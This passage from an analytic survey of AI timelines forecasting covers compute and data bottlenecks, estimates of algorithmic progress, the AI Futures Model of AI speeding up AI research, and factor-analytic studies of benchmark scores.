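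Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether more researchers could make up for a shortage of compute. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can largely replace compute. If it is below 1, a shortage of compute will eventually hold research back, however many researchers there are.

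As chips became cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this implies a σ of 2.58, meaning that a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to 28% more compute per employee. But frontier models grew over the same period, so each realistic experiment also needed more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

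Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and their most important data series was largely assumed. They took OpenAI's 2024 division of compute from one press report and applied the same ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance. The study therefore shows which measurement would settle the question but gives little reason to prefer either answer.

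### Three, six or sixteen times a year

Forecasters usually express algorithmic progress as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI compares several estimates, including two by Anson Ho and colleagues and one by Aaron Scher.

| Yearly fall | Estimate | What it measures | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Efficiency of pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text | 1.5 to 64 |
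| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute behind a given general capability score | 2 to 50 |
| 16-fold | Scher, 2025 | Training compute of successive models that reach a fixed capability level | 2 to 200, around his overall guess of 20 |

The 3-fold estimate comes from a statistical model that assumes algorithms improve steadily and every developer has equally good ones. Parker Whitfill has argued that, because of the second assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate. The 6-fold estimate uses a broader measure of ability and includes some of the gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

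Scher's method is the most affected by developers catching up. A developer who arrives late can use distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of an earlier model's abilities with 3% of the compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute already used to train the larger model. A high rate is therefore more relevant to how soon competitors could copy an HLMI than to when the first one arrives. If the first cost $1 billion to train, a copy three years later would cost $37 million at the 3-fold rate and about $240,000 at the 16-fold rate, even with no change in chip prices.

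Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Other figures look similar but measure something else. For example, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that a widely cited 3-fold rate refers to the cost of running models, not training them.

Even an exact rate would not be safe to extend into the future. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly growth of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and round the result down to 10-fold growth in effective compute. The calculation summarizes the past decade reasonably well, but as a forecast it assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if investment stopped. This would be plausible if the gains came mainly from many small improvements, as Genewein and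 colleagues claim. However, the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute caused much of the measured rate.

Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers training the same modern type of Transformer with more compute each year. Its efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. A forecaster using the LSTM baseline could therefore record rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented anything. The algorithmic rate was the largest error in Cotra's forecast, so anyone who corrects her figure needs to check what the replacement measures.

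### When data runs out

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text was roughly 300 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, a balanced training run would use all of it at about 3 × 10^27 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would take about 3 × 10^28. Better filtering can't postpone the shortage for long, because most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages. If a developer filters too strictly, the model has to be trained on the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than training on a larger, lower-quality collection.

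Better algorithms can help by learning more from each token. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' finding that most algorithmic progress has been of this kind. Developers can also turn compute into data, for example by having a model write training text. Writing a token takes about 2*N* operations and training on it takes 6*N*, so if the model that writes the text is the same size as the one trained on it, generating the text adds about a third to the compute needed for training. Patel and Han report that AI laboratories use such synthetic data widely, but they didn't test whether it can enlarge a dataset without making the model worse.

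Reinforcement learning is another way to make data with compute. The developer builds an environment, such as a set of programming tasks with automatic tests. The model makes many attempts, a checker scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, each good example takes a hundred attempts on average. As the model improves, it needs fewer attempts per good example, until the tasks are too easy for it to learn anything from them.

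This method has already changed which inputs matter. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. By this account, 18 months of improvement came from post-training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning, and a map that tracked only pretraining would have shown almost none of it.

Environments still have to be built, and the checker is often the difficult part. A computer can test a program in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether a business plan was good. The argument over the hard paths hypothesis in MTAIR was about this dependency. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that such shortages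 would slow very rapid progress but not stop it from accelerating. That leaves open the length of the delay, which anyone estimating dates needs to know.

### Chips, power and money

Compute depends on data centres, which need processors, fast memory to supply them with data, a building, cooling and electricity. These inputs form an AND gate, meaning that every one is required, so a company with a warehouse full of chips but no power connection has no additional compute. Their lead times also differ. A developer can sign a contract for chips in a day, but a new chip factory or power line takes years to build.

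Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate that the total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. Most of the growth in compute comes from spending. On Genewein and colleagues' figures, better hardware alone gives 1.5-fold a year, and investment multiplies that by 2.5. The difference is large even over four years:

With growing investment: (1.5 × 2.5)^4 ≈ 198-fold

With constant investment: 1.5^4 ≈ 5-fold

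A company that spent $100 billion in 2026 would have to spend $3.9 trillion in 2030 to stay on the first path. Very few organisations could pay that, so money may become a limit even if engineers solve every problem with chips and power.

AI laboratories' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but outside investors pay for most of the laboratories' spending. AI capabilities therefore affect compute largely through investors' expectations. A disappointing model could reduce the supply of chips two years later, and an impressive model could increase the supply before earning any revenue.

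Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. It considered the physical limits set by electricity, chip production, data and delays in moving information around a very large system, and expected electricity and chips to be the tightest limits. But a balanced run of that size would need more than 800 trillion tokens, even at 20 tokens per parameter. That is well beyond the stock of public human text, so the hardware forecast matters for HLMI only if synthetic data, reinforcement learning or some other source can fill the gap.

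### What outsiders can measure

The inputs at the start of the chain are the easiest to observe, because chips, buildings and power connections are physical and expensive, and many companies handle them. It is much harder to find out what a laboratory does with its chips. The table summarises the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collected and the open models used by Barnett and by Patel and Han.

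| Input | Status | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and text collections of open models | Published | Enough detail to repeat experiments, but nothing about closed models |
| Laboratories' revenue | Partly published | About threefold growth a year, from infrequent figures |
| Stock of AI chips | Estimated | About 3.3-fold growth a year |
| Compute per training run | Estimated | Growth of 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, but few data since 2024 |
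| Staff | Estimated | Growth of 2- to 3-fold a year, without separating researchers from other employees |
| Spending on data | Mostly hidden | Few estimates, though suppliers' revenue gives a clue |
| Compute for post-training | Mostly hidden | Few published figures or scaling laws |
| Compute for running AI systems that help with research | Hidden | No figures for its share of research spending |

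Without training figures since 2024, forecasters cannot tell whether a better model reflects a better algorithm or a larger training budget. This makes estimates of algorithmic progress less reliable.

Published estimates of the ratio of OpenAI's research compute to its training compute in 2024 differ by a factor of 27. Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on research compute as on training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. The difference may be partly because the second estimate counts every training run that didn't produce a released model as an experiment.

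Companies sometimes disclose how much a figure has changed but not its starting level. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean a rise from 0.01% to 1%, which would hardly affect other research, or from 0.5% to 50%, which would transform it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories should publish how they divide their spending. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, as an easy way to learn whether a shortage of staff or compute is holding research back.

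## The AI Futures Model and the feedback from AI to AI research

AI companies use coding assistants to build the next generation of AI, which is then better at coding. On a dependency map, this adds an arrow from AI capabilities back to the research that produces them. Neither MTAIR's map nor the 2023 chain of ten steps includes this arrow.

A forecaster using a map with no feedback loop can date the inputs and work forward through the AND and OR gates, visiting each node once. If the map has a loop, the forecaster has to move through time in small steps, because this month's AI affects how much research gets done, and that research determines next month's AI. The strength of each arrow then matters far more, since a small error compounds on every trip around the loop.

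### Davidson's model and GATE

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 was an early attempt to calculate such a loop. Like Cotra, he started from the compute that a human-level AI might need. He then divided software and hardware research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would have to grow for AI to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Each newly automated task speeds up research, which raises effective compute and lets AI automate further tasks. A LessWrong post, *the ai explosion might never happen*, gives his median estimate for the time between AI automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks as 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to AI Futures (2025), the forecasting group that built the most detailed successor, the model predicts the late 2020s or early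 2030s when given newer data on compute and algorithms.

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, includes the whole economy in the feedback loop. Investment buys compute, compute produces more capable AI, and the AI automates work, which raises output and pays for more investment. The model also makes rapid expansion of compute expensive, to represent the difficulty of building capacity quickly. Its median settings give AGI in 2034.

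### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model appeared in December 2025 and replaced the models behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding at the start of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland each enter their own estimates, and the software runs many simulations with values drawn from those estimates.

The model follows the leading AI company. It takes the company's compute and human staff over time as given, and divides the compute in fixed shares between training, experiments and running AI coders. At each moment it makes five calculations:

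1. Effective compute *E* is training compute *C* multiplied by software efficiency *S*, so *E* = *C* × *S*.
2. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can do. People do the rest, and the two together supply coding labour, *L*.
3. Coding labour and experiment compute, *K*, determine experiment throughput, *X*, which is how much experimental work the company gets through:

   *X* = [*a*(*K*^0.65)^ρ + (1 − *a*)(*L*^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

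4. Research effort *R* is throughput multiplied by research taste, *T*, so *R* = *T* × *X*. Taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
5. Research effort improves software at the rate d*S*/d*t* = *S*^(1 − β) × *R*, and the new value of *S* goes back into the first step.

The exponent 0.5 means that four times as many coders get only twice as much done, because work is hard to divide. The weight *a* sets the relative importance of compute and labour, and β sets how much harder improvements become as software gets better. If ρ is zero, enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute, but if ρ is negative, scarce compute caps research however many coders there are. The model's median for ρ is about −0.155.

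The table shows throughput when compute stays fixed and coding labour grows. The weight *a* is 0.63, a value chosen for this example.

| Coding labour | Throughput, ρ = −0.155 | Throughput, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.1 times | 2.3 times |
| 10,000 times | 3.9 times | 5.5 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 times | 13 times |
| Unlimited | 20 times | Unlimited |

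Even a hundredfold increase in coding labour only doubles the pace of research, so automating coding would help less than one might expect. The speedup from unlimited coding labour is very uncertain, and the model's 90% range runs from 2-fold to 201-fold.

### The milestones after automated coding

The model has three stages, in which AI automates coding, then research taste, and then improves itself without human researchers. Five milestones divide the stages.

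| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | The company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the gap between its best and its median researcher |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
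| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best people by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The fourth milestone is the closest to HLMI, though it requires the level of top experts, which is a higher standard than most definitions set. It also depends on one of the weakest arrows, the conversion from AI research ability to general ability, which AI Futures calls very rough. The model is therefore more informative about when AI could do AI research than about when it could do law or medicine.

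### When research speeds itself up

Suppose AI does all the research and the company's compute stays fixed. Two quantities then determine whether progress accelerates. Each doubling of software efficiency multiplies research effort by 2^*m*, because better AI does better research. But keeping up the same pace after each doubling takes 2^β times as much effort, because researchers have already made the easier improvements. The time each doubling takes is therefore

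previous doubling time × 2^(β − *m*).

Progress speeds up by itself if *m* is larger than β, but if *m* is smaller, each doubling takes longer than the one before, although progress continues. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* expresses the condition for acceleration as *r* > 1, where *r* corresponds to *m*/β here.

In the next table β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold.

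| *m* | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 9.7 months | 5.2 months | 4.7 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 14.8 months | 27.6 months | 30 years |

Taken literally, the first row reaches infinite efficiency after five years and four months. But real software has limits, and Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend such a curve into an S shape long before then.

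The AI Futures Model's median case resembles the last row. If research taste were the only thing improving, each doubling would take about 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. Progress can still be rapid when the doublings slow down, because the company keeps buying compute. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years. He raised this to 60%, mainly because AI could also speed up chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out.

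Each cycle of the feedback loop also takes time, because a better training method helps with research only after the company has trained a new model with it. In the first row of the table, if each doubling needed a training run of at least three months, the doublings would stop getting shorter at the eighth, and growth would become ordinary exponential growth. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that forecasters have neglected this "generation time", and that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. AI Futures added retraining to its model in August 2026, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

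### Three ways to date the automated coder

To get a date from these equations, a forecaster must decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. Cotra and Davidson based their compute requirements on the brain. The AI Futures Model originally used time horizon instead. The research organisation METR measures this as the length of task, in skilled human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate. The forecaster extends the trend in time horizon and picks the horizon at which AI could replace a company's coders.

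Both choices are difficult. Kokotajlo wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be a hundred years. The shape of the trend matters as much. AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so he and Lifland expect the horizon to grow faster than exponentially at some point. In December 2025, when Kokotajlo assumed exponential growth instead and changed nothing else, his date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034.

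AI Futures therefore added two other anchors in August 2026. The one it trusts most is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, the gain above normal speed grows exponentially. If uplift is *U* today, the gain doubles every *d* months and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *V*, then

months remaining = *d* × log₂[(*V* − 1)/(*U* − 1)].

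| Assumptions | Months remaining |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians: *U* = 2, *d* = 5, *V* = 20 | 21 |
| The same, with *V* = 32 | 25 |
| The same, with *d* = 3.5 | 15 |
| The same, with *U* = 4 | 13 |
| The same, with *U* = 1.04 | 44 |

Kokotajlo's medians give a date of spring 2028. The result depends heavily on present uplift and hardly at all on the threshold, which causes much trouble with time horizons. A 2026 METR study found an uplift of between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a typical uplift of 1.25-fold for a model released in September 2025 and 4-fold for one released in April 2026. Those surveys covered different groups and used different averages, so they are also weak evidence about the doubling time.

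The third anchor is revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. AI Futures extends that relationship and guesses how much a developer would earn once it had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers, as well as on capability.

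All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found reassuring because he had chosen the inputs without working out the dates they would produce. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be. The same few people set all the inputs, and AI Futures admits that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views. Lifland had also seen results from the simple uplift model before he chose his uplift figures.

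### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The December 2025 model had already delayed AI Futures' forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the automated coder. With median settings, it predicted one at the end of 2031, about five years later than the *AI 2027* model had.

| Reason for the delay | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
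| Updated estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute counts as an input to research | 1 year |

About three years of the five-year change in the forecast came from correcting how the model represents the feedback from AI to AI research. New observations explain little of the change. The old model ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements, so a constant twofold boost from AI would have doubled the speed of software progress forever. A bug also exaggerated the help from early AI systems.

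Events then moved the forecast earlier. In AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

The main evidence was faster growth in time horizons. METR had released a new version of its measurements, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the steep trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. That change was a judgement about what the measurements mean, so the April shift was only partly a response to data. The commercial success of Claude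 Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, also supported the shift. Its annualised revenue reached more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

The August update, apparently the latest as of early October, moved the dates only slightly earlier. AI Futures also compared events with its *AI 2027* scenario and judged that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. *AI 2027* placed automated coding 1.75 years after its publication. At 75% of that pace, automated coding would take 2.3 years and arrive in mid-2027. At 60%, it would take 2.9 years and arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier to account for this comparison. The scenario's mid-2026 section was less accurate. It had China's government merging the country's AI projects, and AI Futures found no sign of that.

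Brendan Halstead, who added his own forecast in August, thought the model was too confident. It gave him a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80% to allow for errors and for obstacles such as AI systems that companies can't trust to work unsupervised. Since August, all three forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they would be too early if governments deliberately slowed AI development.

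### Whether fixed compute holds research back

Whitfill and Wu could not determine from their data whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. In the AI Futures Model, this depends on the substitution parameter ρ.

Thomas Kwa criticised the choice of ρ in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He asked Lifland why the model didn't set ρ to zero, which is within its plausible range. Lifland answered that unlimited compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed number of researchers, which he found implausible. Kwa was less troubled by this. He also pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10-fold to 100-fold in the years that matter, so the choice has little effect on the dates. The throughput table supports him, since a hundredfold increase in labour raises throughput 2.1-fold or 2.3-fold, depending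 on the version. The two versions diverge substantially only when labour outgrows compute by a factor of thousands, so ρ matters more for how fast AI improves after it automates research than for when it does so.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares past software progress with the growth in research effort behind it. It finds that software probably improves faster than effort grows, which would make the feedback strong enough for progress to accelerate once AI does the research. However, it measures effort by the number of human researchers, whose compute for experiments was also growing. If the extra compute caused part of the progress, the same growth in labour without new chips would achieve less.

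Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* rejects forecasts that the speed-up AI gives to AI research will grow from 2-fold to 100-fold within a few years, counting the time experiments take. It describes language models as becoming more reliable where they already work and gradually reaching new areas, with no sign of the sudden superiority that AlphaGo showed in Go. In the throughput example, even unlimited coders speed up progress by much less than 100-fold, so a speed-up that large would need much better research taste or much more compute.

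### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues made the most direct estimate of the loop's present strength in September 2026. They multiply three quantities, and progress in AI accelerates by itself if the product exceeds 1:

return to research × research productivity gained per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort were both roughly tripling each year, so the ratio is about 1. They use 6.5 for the last quantity, which means tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition becomes 1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1, so each index point has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents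 appeared.

That gives the loop a strength of about 0.6. A loop with a strength below 1 can't sustain an acceleration, but it still amplifies growth from other sources. Each improvement brings a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.6 of that, and so on, for a total of about 2.4 times the original. Cunningham and colleagues also find that the 9% has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

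The gap between 9% and 15% depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues chose the threefold rate, but some published estimates are much higher. The table shows the threshold at other rates, with the growth of research effort unchanged.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
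| 6-fold | 1.6 | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7.3% |

At the 6-fold rate the loop is almost at the threshold, and at Epoch AI's best guess of 10-fold the loop has already crossed it. An error in the estimate of research effort could have the opposite effect. Companies have recently expanded the compute they use to run AI assistants, and if that makes total effort grow faster than threefold, the return falls and the threshold rises. The conclusion that AI hasn't reached self-sustaining acceleration is reasonable, but these numbers alone aren't enough to establish it.

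Developers report larger effects than outside surveys do. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collected, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and its staff reported roughly fourfold productivity with Claude Mythos Preview. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of between 1.4-fold and 2-fold. Merged code is a poor measure of progress because AI makes low-value code easy to write. Even a real fourfold gain in coding would speed up research only 1.3-fold in the throughput example, so engineers' reports of large gains are compatible with modest acceleration overall.

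A loop that passes the threshold can also stall later. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient less than doubles total efficiency, because the other process still needs as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They add that AI could become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, while its broader abilities lag behind. An indicator based on AI research alone would then give a false alarm about HLMI.

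### Criticism of the model's parameters and structure

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and METR objects that such a complex model is hard to understand and sensitive to its assumptions. The most serious example is the parameter for whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, since changing it can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures' forecasters replied that only a few of the parameters matter much, and that they used time horizons because they hadn't had time to build an alternative. The August anchors largely answer this criticism, since a forecaster can now make a forecast without time horizons.

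Kwa built a simpler version of the AI Futures Model, with eight parameters, to see which conclusions would still hold. In this version, if AI can do a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly, people concentrate on the rest and work gets done 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast, or ten times as fast at 90% automation. The AI Futures Model allows a little substitution between tasks, which raises the maximum speedup at 90% automation to 32 times. Kwa's version also leaves out research taste and never quite reaches full automation. It still projects that AI will do 99% of AI research in 2032, at the median, and that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

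This suggests that early dates are possible without an intelligence explosion, as long as compute and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. But Kwa took his starting values from other AI forecasts and from asking around, and he spent about 15 hours on the project. His result shows that the longer model's conclusion doesn't depend on its complexity, but not that the assumptions the two models share are right.

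One commenter on the August update questioned the use of uplift to predict when an automated coder will arrive. By Kwa's formula, a company reaches 20-fold uplift when AI does 95% of the work. If the other 5% still needs people, the company can't dismiss its engineers, however fast they have become. AI Futures avoids this problem by assuming that AI will eventually do every coding task better than people. That may well be true, but the uplift trend provides no evidence of when AI will surpass people at the last of those tasks.

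Research taste is the part of the model with the least evidence. The forecasters originally assumed that researchers in the top 0.1% choose experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's, and that the same pattern continues above the human range. An AI three times as far above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable. Kwa doubted that anyone could know this, and also doubted that a company's taste is the average of its researchers', since the best few set the direction for everyone. The forecasters agreed that the average was a simplification they hadn't had time to improve. Their evidence for the pattern within the human range was a survey of 12 people.

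This assumption also explains much of the disagreement inside the group. According to AI Futures, Kokotajlo expects faster progress after automated coding mainly because he thinks AI's research taste will improve more quickly. In August his median for that rate was 3, and Lifland's was 2.3. Lifland had raised his from 2.1 after early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

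*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that independent institutions stress-test influential models of this kind and compare their predictions with events. There is little to compare so far. Kwa considered running his model on pre-2026 data but concluded that this probably wasn't feasible, because AI did so little AI research before 2025.

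## Dependencies among capabilities estimated from test scores

Test scores could replace some of the expert judgement behind maps such as Cremer and Whittlestone's. Researchers can compare the scores of thousands of language models on the same benchmarks. They can also train a model on one skill and see whether it then learns a second skill faster.

### A few factors behind many scores

Factor analysis starts with a table of test scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. It is used to estimate a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for most of the differences among the models. Principal component analysis, a closely related method, finds the weighted averages of the test scores that capture the most variation.

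*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on eight tests. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests and explained nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and coding, and a third, mainly for programming, brought the total to about 97%.

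Within a family of models trained in the same way, the general component also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about the same amount of general capability, though the amount differed between families.

Newer studies also find that a few factors are enough, but disagree about how many. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one, and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds two, the second of which separates tests by subject. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) settles on four. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds eight, including long-document comprehension and social judgement.

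| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | Three factors |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 8 | Three components explain about 97%, the first nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | One factor explains 75% |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026 | 84 | 133 | Two factors predict missing scores best |

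Part of the disagreement comes from the rule each study used to decide how many factors to keep. The study that found one factor kept only factors larger than those that random data would produce. The study that found eight required its factors to explain 85% of the variation, so a single factor explaining 75% would not have been enough. The choice of tests matters too. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting results partly to test collections that don't cover enough kinds of ability.

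These factors do not yet map dependencies between abilities. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that "general intelligence" in psychology describes correlations between abilities rather than simply the number of abilities. A large general factor shows that models good at one thing tend to be good at others, but it can't show which ability, if any, makes the others possible, because correlations have no direction.

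### Ordering skills by who has them

One way to infer the direction of a dependency is to look for asymmetries in which skills models master together. *SkillEval* (2026) sorts test questions into 100 named skills, decides which models have mastered each one, and draws a graph based on which skills the same models have mastered. Its two main quantities are the share of models with skill B that also have skill A, and the odds ratio, which compares the odds of having A between models with and without B.

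Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of 200 models master B. Of these, 95 also master A, while only 40 of the other 100 do. Then

P(A | B) = 95/100 = 95%

P(B | A) = 95/135 = 70%

odds ratio = (95/5) / (40/60) = 28.5

If models with skill B almost always have skill A, but many models have A without B, then A looks like the earlier skill. In one version of the graph, a model counts as having a skill if it answers more than half of that skill's questions correctly. With this threshold, the graph orders 1,325 pairs of skills, about a quarter of all possible pairs.

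The graph leaves out a direct link between two skills if they are also connected through a third. This makes the graph easier to read but hides cases in which one skill also helps the other directly. More seriously, the lopsided pattern would look the same if A merely took less compute than B and neither skill helped with the other.

### Scale as a common cause

This objection applies to any map drawn from correlated scores, because scale is a common cause of progress on nearly every test. If compute is the only thing connecting A and B, and the relationships are linear, then

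correlation of A with B = (correlation of A with compute) × (correlation of B with compute).

Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between those from the same category. By this formula, a common cause that correlated at 0.82 with every benchmark would produce the first figure even if no capability depended on another. The small gap between the two figures also suggests that most of the correlation comes from something much broader than links between related skills.

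Epoch AI warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks that span long periods. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, also from Epoch AI, finds only one component besides general capability that might not be noise, and even that one is borderline. It combines strength at working as an agent with weakness at vision and perhaps mathematics.

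Researchers can try to remove the effect of scale statistically. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that earlier factor studies left out model size, so their main factor represented it instead. In his model, size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. Applying this model to a large set of leaderboard results removed the dominant factor that appeared to represent size, and predicted scores on new tests better than the method of Ruan and colleagues.

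This is a good reason to distrust arrows drawn from raw scores. But parameter count is only one part of scale, and models of the same size can differ in training data, methods and training time. Removing the effect of size also still leaves only correlations, which don't show which way an arrow should point.

### A causal graph from leaderboard results

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) holds scale fixed by comparing models that started from the same base model. A base model is a network that has been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned, or adapted to particular uses. Hobbyists and companies publish hundreds of fine-tuned versions of popular base models, so the comparison doesn't require training new ones.

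The data come from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which lists 4,576 models with scores on six tests. Three of the tests matter most here. BBH covers many kinds of reasoning, IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, and MATH Lvl 5 has difficult mathematics problems.

The base model is a confounder, a common cause of the scores being compared. Before any fine-tuning, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B scores 61% on BBH, 36% on IFEval and 29% on MATH, while Meta's Llama-3-8B scores 46%, 12% and 5%. If a researcher pools models fine-tuned from both, the three abilities will seem to rise together, even if no fine-tuning run improved more than one of them. Models fine-tuned from the same base model share its network size and pretraining compute, so those can't explain any pattern that remains among them.

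The method then needs several assumptions:

- A few hidden capabilities determine the test scores, and each score is a weighted sum of them.
- The weights in those sums are the same for every base model.
- The capabilities form a graph without loops. Its arrows run the same way for every base model but can differ in strength.
- Apart from the arrows, whatever raises one capability is roughly independent of whatever raises another.

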